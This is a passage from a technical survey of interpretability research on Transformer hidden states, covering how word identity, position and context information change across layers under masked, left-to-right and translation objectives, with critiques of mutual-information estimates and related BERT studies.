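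Voita and colleagues took their expectations from the information bottleneck, a theory that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek published in 1999 and that Tishby and Zaslavsky applied to deep networks in 2015. According to the theory, a good representation Z of an input X keeps what helps to predict the output Y and drops the rest. Formally, it maximises

I(Z; Y) − λ I(Z; X)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, and λ sets the price of keeping information about the input. What a network should drop therefore depends on Y, and the three objectives have different Ys. A single token's state has a second job that the theory doesn't cover, which is to supply information to the other tokens in the sentence.

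### Counting bits with clusters

The mutual information between a word W and a second variable C is the uncertainty about the word that disappears once C is known:

I(W; C) = H(W) − H(W | C)

H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the word. Suppose a text contains only the words "is" and "was", equally often, so that specifying one takes 1 bit. Let C be the group that a word's hidden state falls into. If every group contains only one of the two words, knowing the group identifies the word, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If every group is a 90–10 mixture, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If every group is half "is" and half "was", the mutual information is zero.

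Earlier studies formed the groups by dividing each neuron's range into bins. That is possible for layers of up to 12 neurons, but 30 bins for each of 512 neurons would make 30⁵¹² groups. Voita and colleagues used k-means clustering instead. At each layer, they collected the hidden states of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters of nearby vectors. The estimate is the mutual information between the token and its cluster.

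Sampling error inflates this estimate, but in a way that makes any loss of identity look smaller than it is. A table of 1,000 tokens by 10,000 clusters has 10 million cells, twice the number of occurrences, and counts this sparse make tokens and clusters look related even when they aren't. If all tokens were equally common and all clusters equally large, chance alone would produce roughly 1.5 bits out of a possible 10. The error is much smaller when one word dominates each cluster, because most cells would then stay empty however many occurrences were sampled. It therefore raises the low points of a curve more than the high ones.

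### Falling, and in one case rising again

In language models, information about the current token falls steadily from layer to layer. This fits the theory, since much of what identifies the current word doesn't help predict the next one. In translation models, it falls much less, presumably because the decoder needs the word's identity to translate it.

In a model trained with MLM, information about the word's identity decreases through the lower layers and then recovers in the top two. The model read ordinary text for this measurement, with no masked or replaced words. Voita and colleagues call the first stage context encoding, in which the hidden state takes in information about the surrounding words and becomes a more general description of the word. They call the second stage token reconstruction, in which the exact word becomes recognisable again.

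In a second measurement, Voita and colleagues tested which word the top layers reconstruct, using only tokens that the masking procedure had replaced with a random word. In "my dog is apple", for example, the input word is "apple" and the correct answer is "hairy". Information about the input word fell with depth, and information about the correct answer rose. The top layers thus predict the word that belongs in the position. In ordinary text, this is usually the word that is already there, so predicting it looks like recovering the input word. In LM, information about the current word also fell while information about the next word rose, but the two processes overlapped more.

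The recovery seems to conflict with a basic theorem, the data-processing inequality. Each layer computes its output from the layer below and nothing else, so a whole layer can never contain more information about the input than the layer below it:

I(X; layer l + 1) ≤ I(X; layer l)

The theorem applies to all the hidden states of a layer together. The next state of "hairy" depends on the current states of all the tokens in the sentence, so it can gain information about "hairy" that its current state lacks. Attention in the lower layers may have copied that information into the states of "dog" and "is", and later layers can copy it back. The other words also make some candidates more likely, since "my dog is" goes better with "hairy" than with "Tuesday". Voita and colleagues conclude that the regained information comes from the other tokens, but their measurement doesn't distinguish information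 that was copied from information that the context implies. It also can't rule out that the state of "hairy" held the information all along, in a form that the clusters didn't pick up.

### What a hidden state's nearest neighbours have in common

As a check that doesn't depend on estimating mutual information, Voita and colleagues looked at which hidden states lie closest together. They picked 100 words at random from the 5,000 most frequent and collected 1,000 occurrences of each. For every occurrence, they found its nearest neighbours at each layer and counted how often these shared a given property with it. A high count means the layer groups hidden states by that property.

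The test for token identity combines 1,000 occurrences of each word with 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar input vectors, so "is" must be distinguished from "are", "was" and "were". If a layer retained no information about identity, only about 10% of the neighbours would be the same word. The resulting curves closely resemble those for mutual information, including the recovery in the masked model. In a two-dimensional plot, occurrences of these four verbs mix increasingly with depth in the translation model and LM. When 15% of tokens are masked or replaced, as in training, the masked tokens first form a separate cluster in the masked model, then join the words they stand for in later layers.

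To measure how well the models preserve position, Voita and colleagues compared each occurrence's place in the sentence with the places of its five nearest neighbours. Position information fades with depth in both language models. The translation model preserves it best, and occurrences of "it" are still visibly ordered by position at its top layer. *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, a web article that accompanies the paper, therefore concludes that MLM preserves identity best and translation preserves position best. The bottleneck theory would predict the loss of position in the language models, since neither has to output positions.

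The remaining two properties concern context, and the first is the identity of the neighbouring words. In LM, the previous word matters less and less across the layers, while the next word, which the model has to predict, matters more. In MLM, the importance of both neighbours grows up to the second layer and then declines. This decline begins well before the word's own identity recovers in the top two layers, so the two stages are not sharply separated.

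The other property is the CCG supertag, a label from combinatory categorial grammar that describes a word's syntactic role by the phrases it combines with. A transitive verb such as "chased" has the supertag (S\NP)/NP because it takes a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to form a sentence. An automatic tagger supplied the labels. Because a supertag has a left and a right part, what a state contains about the syntax before and after the word can be measured separately. In LM, states first gain information about the left part, then lose it as information about the right part forms. The supertag matters less in the higher layers of the masked model, whereas the translation model still groups words by supertag near the top.

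In the middle layers of the masked model, occurrences of different words lie close together when the words play similar roles in similar surroundings, which suggests that information about role and context replaces word identity there. These results also fit Zhang and Bowman's (2018) finding, cited by Voita and colleagues, that untrained recurrent networks preserve word identity better than trained ones, since nothing in an untrained network favours context over the word itself.

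### Does the measurement show a loss of information?

Cluster-based estimates of mutual information belong to a family of methods that was already disputed in 2019. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a small network first gains information about its input during training and then loses it, and they linked this "compression" to good performance on new data. Their phases occur over training time rather than across layers, as context encoding and token reconstruction do. But both studies estimate information by sorting continuous values into a limited number of groups and counting them.

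In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper) showed how much the measured compression depends on the way activations are grouped into bins. They reproduced the compression from the 2017 experiment, but it disappeared when they replaced the network's activation function, tanh, with the more common ReLU. Tanh turns every large input into a value near 1 or −1. As the weights grow during training, more activations land in the two outermost of the 30 bins, and the estimated mutual information for a single neuron drops towards 1 bit even though the exact values still differ. ReLU has no upper limit, so its values keep spreading over more bins. Saxe and colleagues also describe linear networks that compute the same function but have different estimated mutual information. They found no evident causal link between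 compression and performance on new data.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) drew a stronger conclusion from the same problem in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. If a network adds no noise to its activations and its activation function is strictly increasing, then for almost all weights different inputs produce different activations, so the input can be recovered from the exact activations. For a finite list of inputs, the true mutual information is therefore the entropy of the list at every layer and training step. The 2017 experiment used 4,096 inputs, so this entropy was 12 bits. As Goldfeld and colleagues shrank the bins, the estimates levelled off at 12 bits and no longer showed compression.

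Their proof covers simpler networks than a Transformer, but the reasoning probably carries over. Voita and colleagues' models add no noise once trained, and two different sentences will hardly ever produce exactly the same 512 numbers. A token's exact hidden state would then be enough to identify the token at every layer, and the true curve would be flat for all three objectives. The masked model would not, strictly, lose the word's identity in the middle layers or need to recover it.

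Goldfeld and colleagues investigated what the estimates do track by training networks with real noise added after each hidden layer, which makes mutual information finite and meaningful. Mutual information fell when the activations for inputs of the same class moved so close together that the noise made them indistinguishable. In networks without noise, the binned estimates tracked the same clustering. But clustering wasn't necessary for good performance. A network with weights constrained to prevent tight clusters reached 98% accuracy on new data, compared with 97% for the unconstrained network.

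Another workaround is to add noise only when measuring. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several studies that do this. The result is finite, but Saxe and colleagues point out that noise that isn't part of the network's operation is somewhat arbitrary.

The safest reading for the masked model is that occurrences of the same word spread out and mix with those of other words in the middle layers, then separate from them again near the top. The nearest-neighbour check directly supports this reading, but not the stronger claim that information disappears, because it too measures only which states lie close together. Voita and colleagues call direct estimation of mutual information challenging, and they used PWCCA for their later analysis of how much tokens change. The same two stages appear in that analysis.

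If a word's identity were present only in tiny differences between states, it would have almost no effect on the scores a masked model uses to predict a word. So the top layers have to make that identity prominent, whether or not the earlier layers strictly preserved it.

### Identity in the released BERT

These results come from a smaller model than BERT. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested the released BERT-base with a different method. They ran 408 sentence pairs (21,723 tokens) through the model and, for each layer, trained a map from a token's hidden state back to its input vector at layer 0. They counted a prediction as correct if the token's own input vector was the one in the text nearest to the map's output. With an average of 58 tokens per text, guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

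Without a trained map, hidden states stayed close to their own input vectors up to layer 4, and the success rate then fell roughly in a straight line. With a linear map, the rate declined much less and was still 93% at layer 12. So even the simplest kind of probe can read most of what distinguishes a token from the others in its text at every layer. This agrees with Goldfeld and colleagues' argument that clustering can change without information being lost. It also goes further, because a linear map trained on a modest number of examples can't depend on microscopic differences between the states.

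Brunner and colleagues found that a word becomes gradually harder to identify from its hidden state with depth, with no recovery near the top. Token reconstruction could still occur, because their test differs from Voita and colleagues' in ways that could hide it. The version without a learned map compares a state directly with an input vector, so its success rate also falls when the layers move all the states into different coordinates. BERT also transforms the final state before it scores words, so it can predict a word perfectly without that state returning to the word's input vector.

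The test also measures position along with identity. The texts were pairs of similar sentences, and many words occur in both sentences of a pair. In one pair, both sentences mention a company's "growth strategy", and the two copies of "growth" have different input vectors because their positions and segments differ. If a hidden state retains the word's identity but not its position, the map can pick the wrong copy, which counts as an error. Information about position decreased with depth in Voita and colleagues' masked model, so some of the decline in BERT may come from losing position rather than identity.

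The maps also showed that BERT's states encode identity differently at different depths. A map trained on layer 1 was correct less than 70% of the time at layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 was correct 94% of the time at that layer and even more often at most earlier layers. Maps trained on layer 11 worked noticeably worse on layer 12, so the last layer seems to differ from the rest. Brunner and colleagues suspect that the cause is next-sentence prediction, which uses only the CLS token's final state. The last layer could also differ because it prepares the states for word prediction, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

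Brunner and colleagues then measured where the content of a hidden state comes from. They computed how strongly the state of token j at layer l responds to a small change in each input vector x, and expressed the response to token i as a share of the total:

share(i, j) = ‖∂h(j, l)/∂x(i)‖ / Σₖ ‖∂h(j, l)/∂x(k)‖

A token's own input contributed a median of 30.6% to its hidden state after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. If all the tokens in a 58-token text contributed equally, each would contribute 1.7%, so even after the last layer a token's own input contributes about six times the average. It was always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but by the last two, some other token contributed more in 30% of cases. Most of the context came from nearby words, although distant ones became more important in the upper layers.

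This steady fall is compatible with token reconstruction. If the top layers rebuild a word partly from its context, its identity can become clearer while the share from its own input keeps falling. The neighbouring words, however, don't become easier to recover. Brunner and colleagues trained maps to recover them from a hidden state, and these maps did much worse than the ones for the word itself and also became less successful with depth. Voita and colleagues' masked model showed a similar decline after its second layer.

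There is good evidence that in the released BERT, context gradually mixes into each token's state and the word can still be identified from that state throughout. Brunner and colleagues' results neither confirm nor rule out the recovery of word identity in the upper layers. Testing for it would require applying Voita and colleagues' method, which compares occurrences of the same word across many sentences, to those layers.

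Left-to-right models also seem to have a distinct final stage. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, report phases of encoding, elaboration and output preparation in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. They averaged the hidden states over each text, so their results can't show what happens to a single word's identity. Still, output preparation is probably not specific to masked training, although in a masked model the output is usually the same as the input word.

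### Is this why masked training suits encoders?

In 2019, encoders pre-trained with masked language modeling did better on most language-understanding tasks than left-to-right models, and Voita and colleagues proposed an explanation. The upper layers of a left-to-right model lose information about the current word and the words before it, and they represent later words poorly because the model can't attend to them. A masked model's states draw on context from both sides and keep information about the word itself, so a task head has more information to use.

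If the proposal is right, left-to-right models should do especially badly on tasks that label individual words, since these depend most directly on what a word's own state contains. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) made the relevant comparison in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* They trained 38 models of 210 million to a billion weights, most of them on 100 billion tokens, with identical architectures and the same text in the same order. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 datasets with several learning rates and five seeds, for more than 15,000 runs. All the models could attend in both directions during fine-tuning, including those pre-trained with LM.

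MLM did better overall. Its lead was largest in question answering, clear in classifying whole texts, and smaller in search, where it shrank as the models grew. But in finding and classifying names, which requires a label for every word, LM did at least as well as MLM at every size and clearly better at 610 million weights. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the proposal. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that labelling names requires less context from both sides than the other tasks.

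The result weakens the argument that a model is a worse starting point because its top layer loses information about a word's identity, but it doesn't settle what the hidden states contained before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes every layer, and a word's identity that has faded at the top of a left-to-right model may still be easy to recover from lower layers. MLM's remaining advantage may come mostly from being trained to combine context from both sides, the other half of Voita and colleagues' explanation.

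The comparison also depends on how long the models train. LM learns from a prediction at every token, while the masked models in most of these experiments learned from 40% of them. In the 610-million-weight models, LM was ahead until about step 10,000 of 42,000 in text classification and question answering, until about step 20,000 in search, and until the end in labelling names. Combining the objectives did best, and spending the first quarter of training on LM and the rest on MLM beat MLM alone at all three training lengths tested. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) reports a similar gain from temporarily switching a finished encoder to LM while adapting it to medical text.

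Results from the Ettin models, which Weller and colleagues trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, favour MLM more strongly. On MNLI, the encoder with 150 million weights scored 89.2, ahead of the left-to-right model with 400 million at 88.2. Additional masked training of the left-to-right models didn't close this gap. It improved their search scores a good deal, but at 400 million weights the converted model still scored 41.4 against the encoder's 42.2. The left-to-right models were better at generating text, and at a billion weights the left-to-right model led an encoder converted to LM by more than 6 points.

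To explain the disagreement, Weller and colleagues attribute the success of starting with LM to the small amount of data, since an objective that learns from every token has an advantage when tokens are scarce. This is plausible and fits LM's early lead in the other study. But the two groups also differed in how much they trained their models after switching objectives, relative to the training before. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' longest conversion, a left-to-right model that had seen 100 billion tokens received about 52 billion more with MLM, or about half the original amount. Most of the Ettin models received 50 billion after 2 trillion, or one-fortieth.

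Weller and colleagues also used a different form of masked training. To stay close to what the left-to-right model had learned, they had it predict each masked word from the hidden state of the token before it. A token's top-layer state therefore never had to identify the word in its own position, which ordinary MLM requires and token reconstruction provides. If reconstruction is part of why encoders do well, this conversion would leave it out. Neither group measured word identity across the layers. With the Ettin pairs, one could repeat the clustering and nearest-neighbour tests on an encoder, its left-to-right twin and the converted versions of both, and check whether the models whose top layers restore the word also do better after fine-tuning.

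## Which tokens change most, and which influence the others?

Voita and colleagues also measured how much each token changes from one layer to the next and how much it affects the other tokens. In their translation model and LM, frequent words such as "is" change most, and rare words such as "hairy" have the most influence. The masked model only partly follows this pattern. Rare words change more when its upper layers restore word identity, and they aren't the most influential words in its lower layers.

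### Measuring change and influence

Both measurements use PWCCA distance, which is 0 if one set of hidden states is a linear transformation of the other and close to 1 if the two are unrelated.

To measure token change, Voita and colleagues choose a group of tokens, such as all words in a certain frequency range. They run whole sentences through the model, collect the group's hidden states at layers l and l + 1 into two matrices, and compute the PWCCA distance between them. In "my dog is hairy", "is" belongs to a group of frequent tokens and "hairy" to a group of rare ones, so the sentence adds only one row to each group's matrices. A reliable score therefore requires many sentences.

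To measure the influence of "hairy" at layer 3, they run the sentence normally and save the states of "my", "dog" and "is" after that layer. Then they run it again, but prevent the other tokens from attending to "hairy" at layer 3. The influence score is the PWCCA distance between the normal and altered states of the other tokens, pooled over many sentences. Blocking "is" instead gives the score for a frequent word.

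In LM, "hairy" would have no influence in this sentence, because it comes last and no earlier token can attend to it. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) describes the same asymmetry in training. In a text of N tokens, the token at position k serves as context for N − k predictions, while only k − 1 tokens help predict it. In bidirectional training, the two numbers are equal on average. Influence scores for LM therefore depend partly on where in a sentence a group's words tend to occur.

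### Distances between models and between layers

Before dividing tokens into groups, Voita and colleagues compared the three models on all the tokens in 5,000 sentences. The translation model and MLM were closer to each other than either was to LM. They suggest two reasons, which this comparison can't separate: translation and MLM both use context from both sides, and both need information about the current word rather than the next one.

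Voita and colleagues also measured the distance between consecutive layers of each model. In the translation model, each layer changes the hidden states less than the one before. The other two models don't show this steady decline. They connect this with how language models discard information on the way to a prediction, which requires large changes even in later layers. In the masked model, they see two stages, context encoding and token reconstruction.

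### Frequent words change, rare words influence

In the translation model, frequent tokens change more than rare ones at every layer. The same is true of LM, but the difference shrinks towards the top layers. Voita and colleagues speculate that these layers mostly prepare the prediction of the next word, for which the frequency of the current word matters less.

The masked model behaves differently in its two stages. During token reconstruction, rare tokens change more than frequent ones. This may be because the middle layers have turned each word into a more general description, from which a rare word is harder to recover. Context is less likely to narrow the choice to "hairy", for example, than to "is" or "was".

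Rare tokens generally influence other tokens more than frequent ones do. The difference is extreme in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the LM. *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* relates this to how much information a word carries. Rare words carry more information about the sentence, so they affect the other words while changing little themselves, and frequent words take in more from their surroundings.

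Dividing the tokens by part of speech gave similar results. Prepositions, conjunctions and other classes made up of frequent words change more and influence other tokens less. This isn't independent evidence for an effect of frequency, because the same words make up the frequent groups in both analyses. Comparing nouns and prepositions of equal frequency would help separate the effect of frequency from that of part of speech.

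### The word-replacement test

Rare tokens are not the most influential in the lower layers of the masked model. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because masked training replaces some input words with random ones, so the model learns not to rely heavily on a word before it has processed the context.

To test this, they trained new translation and left-to-right models with similar corruption, replacing each input token with a random one 10% of the time. The extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared even though the objectives stayed the same, so corrupting the input is enough to remove it. The test doesn't show whether corruption is the only cause in the masked model, and checking that would require training one without random replacements.

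A rough calculation shows why corruption should affect rare words in particular. If training draws the replacements evenly from a vocabulary of 32,000, each word appears as noise about 3 times per million tokens. A word that naturally occurs 3 times per million is then noise in about half of its appearances, while "the" is noise in less than 1 in 10,000. A model trained this way should therefore learn to rely less on rare words, with almost no change for frequent ones. This effect is weaker in masked training, where random words replace only 1.5% of tokens, but the model must also manage without the words that mask symbols hide.

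The result also changes how an earlier finding is interpreted. In a separate 2019 study, Voita and other colleagues had found that one attention head in the first layer of translation models tends to point to the rarest tokens in a sentence. (A head is one of the parallel attention computations in a layer.) After the replacement test, the researchers considered this more likely to be a form of overfitting than the useful specialisation it had seemed to be. In this kind of overfitting, the model relies too much on the particular rare words in its training sentences.

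### What the scores can miss

PWCCA gives one score to a whole group, so it can't show how much "hairy" changed in a particular sentence. It also ignores linear transformations, so if a layer rotated and stretched the states of all frequent tokens in the same way, their token change would be 0. Adding the same large vector to every state in a group that contained only occurrences of "is" would also count as no change.

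The number of different words in a group could also affect its score, though this is an inference from the PWCCA formula, not a published finding. A group of very frequent tokens may contain only a few dozen words, while an equally large group of rare tokens needs thousands. Suppose that word identity accounts for half of the variance in each group's hidden states and context for the other half. Suppose also that a layer preserves the identity half and replaces the context half with unrelated values. If the group has thousands of words, identity can vary along all 512 directions. With the variance spread evenly, every correlation is 0.5, and the PWCCA distance is also 0.5. If the group has only two words, identity varies along a single direction. The correlation is close to 1 in that direction and 0 in the other 511, so the distance is about 0.96.

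The layer treats both groups the same way, but the group with fewer words appears to change almost twice as much. This would exaggerate the change in frequent tokens, which change more than rare ones in the translation model and LM. It is unlikely to explain the upper layers of the masked model, where rare tokens change more. Matching the groups is difficult because a rare word has few occurrences. The problem affects the influence scores less because they compare the surrounding words, which are varied whether the blocked token is rare or frequent.

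Voita and colleagues interpret token change as the amount of information that tokens receive in a layer. But the feed-forward step also changes each hidden state, without using any other token, so a large token change can come from processing what the token already contains.

The influence score has a different limitation. Because it blocks attention to a token at only one layer, it measures only what that token contributes directly at that layer. By layer 4, "dog" may already contain information about "hairy" from layer 2, so "is" can get that information from "dog" even if it can't attend to "hairy". The score also pools the effects on all other tokens, so a word that strongly affects one neighbour may score lower than a word that slightly affects every token.

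All of these results come from six-layer models. Studies of the released BERT models have used other measures, which can show whether the patterns depend on PWCCA or on model size.

### Self-similarity in BERT

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's hidden state varies from one sentence to another. The self-similarity of a word at layer l is the average cosine similarity between its states in n different contexts:

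SelfSim(w, l) = average of cos(h(a, l), h(b, l)) over all pairs of occurrences a ≠ b of w

If context had no effect, the score would be 1. But even unrelated words can have high cosine similarities, because hidden states tend to point in similar directions. In the last layer of GPT-2, a left-to-right model, two randomly chosen words have a cosine similarity of almost 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average cosine similarity between random words at the same layer from the score.

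Function words such as "the", "of" and "to" have among the lowest self-similarities at all layers of BERT-base, GPT-2 and ELMo. Because these words have few distinct meanings, Ethayarajh concludes that their states vary because of the variety of their contexts rather than ambiguity. This agrees with the finding that frequent words change most in the translation model and LM. But self-similarity measures the accumulated effect of context, not the change in one layer. A frequent word could also have low self-similarity because it occurs in more varied sentences, even if the model changes it no more than other words.

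On average, self-similarity falls with depth in all three models. It might be expected to rise in BERT's top layers if they brought occurrences of the same word back together, as in Voita and colleagues' masked model. Later work showed that the decline depends heavily on a few coordinates with unusually large values. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that self-similarity in BERT and RoBERTa increased when they removed the influence of these outliers. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, removed the five most dominant coordinates and found consistently high self-similarity at every layer of every model they tested. They conclude that information about word identity persists throughout. Neither the original measure nor the corrected one gives clear evidence that self-similarity rises again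 near the top.

Frequency can distort cosine comparisons in another way. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Zhou and colleagues showed in 2021 that rare words occupy less diverse regions of BERT's vector space. Occurrences of a rare word may therefore have similar vectors partly because the word appeared in few different contexts during training.

### How much context enters a hidden state?

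Norm-based analysis splits a token's update into contributions from individual tokens and measures the length of each contribution. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) first applied it to attention alone. The contribution of token j to token i is j's attention weight times a transformed version of j's value vector, so a token with a large weight can still contribute little if its transformed vector is short.

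They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and ranked words by frequency, with 1 for the most frequent. Frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of the transformed vector, but at only 0.06 with the attention weight. Rare and frequent words receive similar attention on average, but rare words pass on longer vectors. This supports Voita and colleagues' finding that rare words have more influence, using a different measure and a larger masked model. But the correlations average over all attention heads, so they can't show whether rare words are less dominant in the lower layers.

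To study the receiving side, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the method to the residual connection and the layer normalization that follow attention. They divide the result for each token into a part from the other tokens and a part from the token itself, which includes the residual connection. The context-mixing ratio is

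r = ‖part from others‖ / (‖part from others‖ + ‖part from itself‖)

In BERT-base, the average ratio is 18.8%, compared with 97.1% when calculated from attention weights alone. It is lower mainly because the residual connection adds the output of attention to a much larger vector. Layer normalization then reduces the contribution of attention a little further.

The ratio is higher in the early layers than in the later ones. In the middle and deep layers, it is 19–30% for mask symbols, compared with 15–20% for tokens overall. The higher ratio for mask symbols makes sense because the model has to infer a masked word from context but can largely preserve a visible word.

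Frequent words take in more context than rare words in BERT-base, but the relationship depends on model size. In the table below, a negative correlation means that frequent words have higher mixing ratios.

| Model | Layers | Average mixing ratio | Correlation of frequency rank with mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 14.9% | −0.71 |
| BERT-base, as released | 12 | 18.8% | −0.54 |
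| BERT-base, mean of 25 seeds | 12 | 17.5% | −0.36 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 18.7% | −0.02 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 27.2% | 0.19 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 26.4% | 0.42 |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 37.3% | 0.24 |

The correlation varies between seeds (standard deviation 0.10), and the released BERT-base shows a stronger relationship than a typical training run. In the smaller models, the relationship disappears or reverses. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that only a sufficiently large model learns to treat frequent and rare words differently in this way.

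Voita and colleagues' masked model is between BERT-small and BERT-medium in size, and the relationship is weak in BERT at that size too. The objective clearly matters in their experiments, because all three of their models are the same size. But the simpler pattern, in which frequent words take in more, may be stronger in a larger masked model than in theirs. The correlations in the table pool all layers, so they don't show whether rare words also change more in BERT's upper layers.

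### Value zeroing

Value zeroing is the closest later relative of token influence. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, replace the value vector of token j with zeros in every attention head of one layer. They then recompute the layer's output for token i and compare it with the normal output:

influence of j on i = 1 − cos(normal h′(i), h′(i) with v(j) = 0)

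This gives a score for every pair of tokens in a sentence, so it doesn't need large groups. Like token influence, it includes the feed-forward step. It also leaves the layer's input unchanged. Deleting a token from the input would change the queries and keys as well, and therefore the attention weights among the remaining tokens.

The two methods differ in what happens to the attention that token j would have received. Suppose "dog" gives a weight of 0.5 to "hairy", 0.3 to itself and 0.2 to "is". The usual implementation of blocking recomputes the weights without "hairy", so the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Value zeroing leaves them at 0.3 and 0.2 and removes only the contribution of "hairy" from the update.

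This matters for tokens with large attention weights and short vectors. In BERT, the separator token often receives a lot of attention while contributing very little, and Kobayashi and colleagues found a weaker form of this pattern for commas and full stops. Blocking such a token would shift its weight to other words and could change the neighbouring tokens a good deal, so it may overstate the influence of punctuation. Because punctuation is very frequent, this bias would make frequent tokens look more influential, so it can't easily explain Voita and colleagues' finding that rare tokens have more influence.

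Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the correct answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", they masked "do", so that BERT had to choose between "do" and "does". Only "pictures" shows that the verb must be plural. Value zeroing assigned more influence to such cue words than other methods for measuring context mixing. Attention weights did worse than random scores. In layers where cue words had more influence, a probe also tended to read singular or plural more easily from the masked position, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

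They also combined the scores from all layers and compared them with how much the correct word's probability fell when they blanked out each input word. The correlation was only 0.26 for pre-trained BERT, although this was the highest of the methods they compared. Measuring influence layer by layer seems to identify relevant words, but it only weakly predicts their effect on the final answer.

Norm-based analysis that included the residual connection performed poorly on the cue words. Its correlation with the probe results was −0.35, or 0.12 when layer normalization was also included, compared with 0.52 for attention alone. Mohebbi and colleagues argue that the residual connection dominates the mixing ratio, and that counting it as the token's own contribution is misleading because the vector it carries already contains context from earlier layers.

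This criticism is more about how to interpret the ratio than about its value. Hidden states can depend heavily on context even if each layer mixes in only a little, because the small amounts add up. If each of 12 layers kept 81.2% of a token's own content, about 8% would remain at the end. Brunner and colleagues' gradient measure gave a median of 10.7% after BERT's last layer. The agreement is only approximate because the two measures define contributions differently.

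The mixing ratio also leaves out the feed-forward step. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, found that this step can change which tokens contribute most to a hidden state. Although it processes each token separately, the state already contains a mixture, and the step can amplify some parts of it. In BERT, it often strengthens connections between pieces of the same word or between words that form a fixed expression. But the residual connection and layer normalization then cancel much of the change. The same happens in GPT-2, so it isn't specific to masked training. The cancellation also suggests that the norm-based scores and value zeroing disagree mainly because of how they treat the residual connection, not because of the missing feed-forward step.

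*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) similarly uses value zeroing to trace how different cue words affect a target word's hidden state. Such experiments add to the results on frequency by showing that a word's influence also depends on its grammatical role.

### Replacing one word at the input

Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, tested a BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They replaced a token in the text with the one whose input vector was most similar and measured how far the text's vectors moved. Replacing a rare word moved them farther at layer 0 than replacing a common one.

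This fits the idea that rare words matter more, but it is weak evidence that they influence other tokens. At layer 0, attention hasn't yet operated, so replacing a word changes only the vector at its own position. The size of the shift shows how far the word is from its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. Conti and colleagues note that common words tend to have close substitutes, but rare words may not.

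Conti and colleagues also followed replacements through the layers, but only the five in each of 500 reviews that caused the smallest initial shift. Most of these involved punctuation marks or numbers. The difference between the original and altered texts grew with depth and then shrank at the last layer, which they attribute to fine-tuning. So even a small change to a common token can spread through BERT. Testing whether the larger shift from a rare word spreads further would require the same measurement on rare words.

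## In what order does linguistic knowledge appear during pre-training?

After about 0.5% of pre-training, a probe can predict a word's part of speech from BERT's hidden states nearly as well as at the end. Names, relations between clauses and facts about the world take longer to learn. Studies of several models have found roughly this order, but their results differ on whether syntax comes before semantics and whether factual knowledge keeps growing until training ends.

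### A recurrent model and its taggers

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, studied a two-layer, left-to-right LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time. They trained it for 50 passes over 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. They also trained separate networks, called taggers, to predict a property of the next word instead of the word itself. The properties included part of speech, semantic category and topic (the Wikipedia article the word came from). After each pass, they used SVCCA to compare the language model's hidden states with those of the finished taggers. A high score with a tagger suggests that the language model represents words much as that tagger does.

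Two language models that differed only in their starting weights never reached a similarity above about 0.64, which sets a realistic ceiling for the taggers. In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the tagger for broad parts of speech. It was least similar to the topic tagger, even less than to a tagger trained on shuffled topic labels. Its similarity to the topic tagger rose during training but took the longest to settle. Saphra and Lopez suggest that learning parts of speech quickly improves predictions of the next word, while topic depends on content words from further back, which the model only gradually learns to remember.

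In the first recurrent layer, similarity to all the taggers fell at the start of training, then recovered. The model seems to begin with simple properties useful for any task and then replace them with more specialised ones.

Saphra and Lopez also tried ordinary probes, but the probes' accuracy hardly changed during training, even though the model's predictions improved a good deal. They concluded that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns. Most later studies of BERT-type models still use probes, sometimes measuring codelength to detect improvements that accuracy misses.

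### Nine properties in five BERTs

The most detailed study of BERT itself is by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, who followed nine properties over two million steps. Five of them concern individual words:

- part of speech
- dependency relation, such as subject or object
- semantic tag, a word class that separates, for example, the different functions of a comma
- named entity, such as a person or an organisation
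- coreference, here whether a word refers to the same thing as another expression in the sentence

The other four are topic, sentiment, question answering and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Five seeds with 58 checkpoints each gave 290 models and 2,610 probing runs.

Each probe applies a linear classifier to a learned weighted average of a token's hidden states from all layers. It labels every token separately, even when the property belongs to the whole text, so in a favourable film review it should label "the" as positive too. The scores are macro-F1, an average over classes that counts rare classes as much as common ones.

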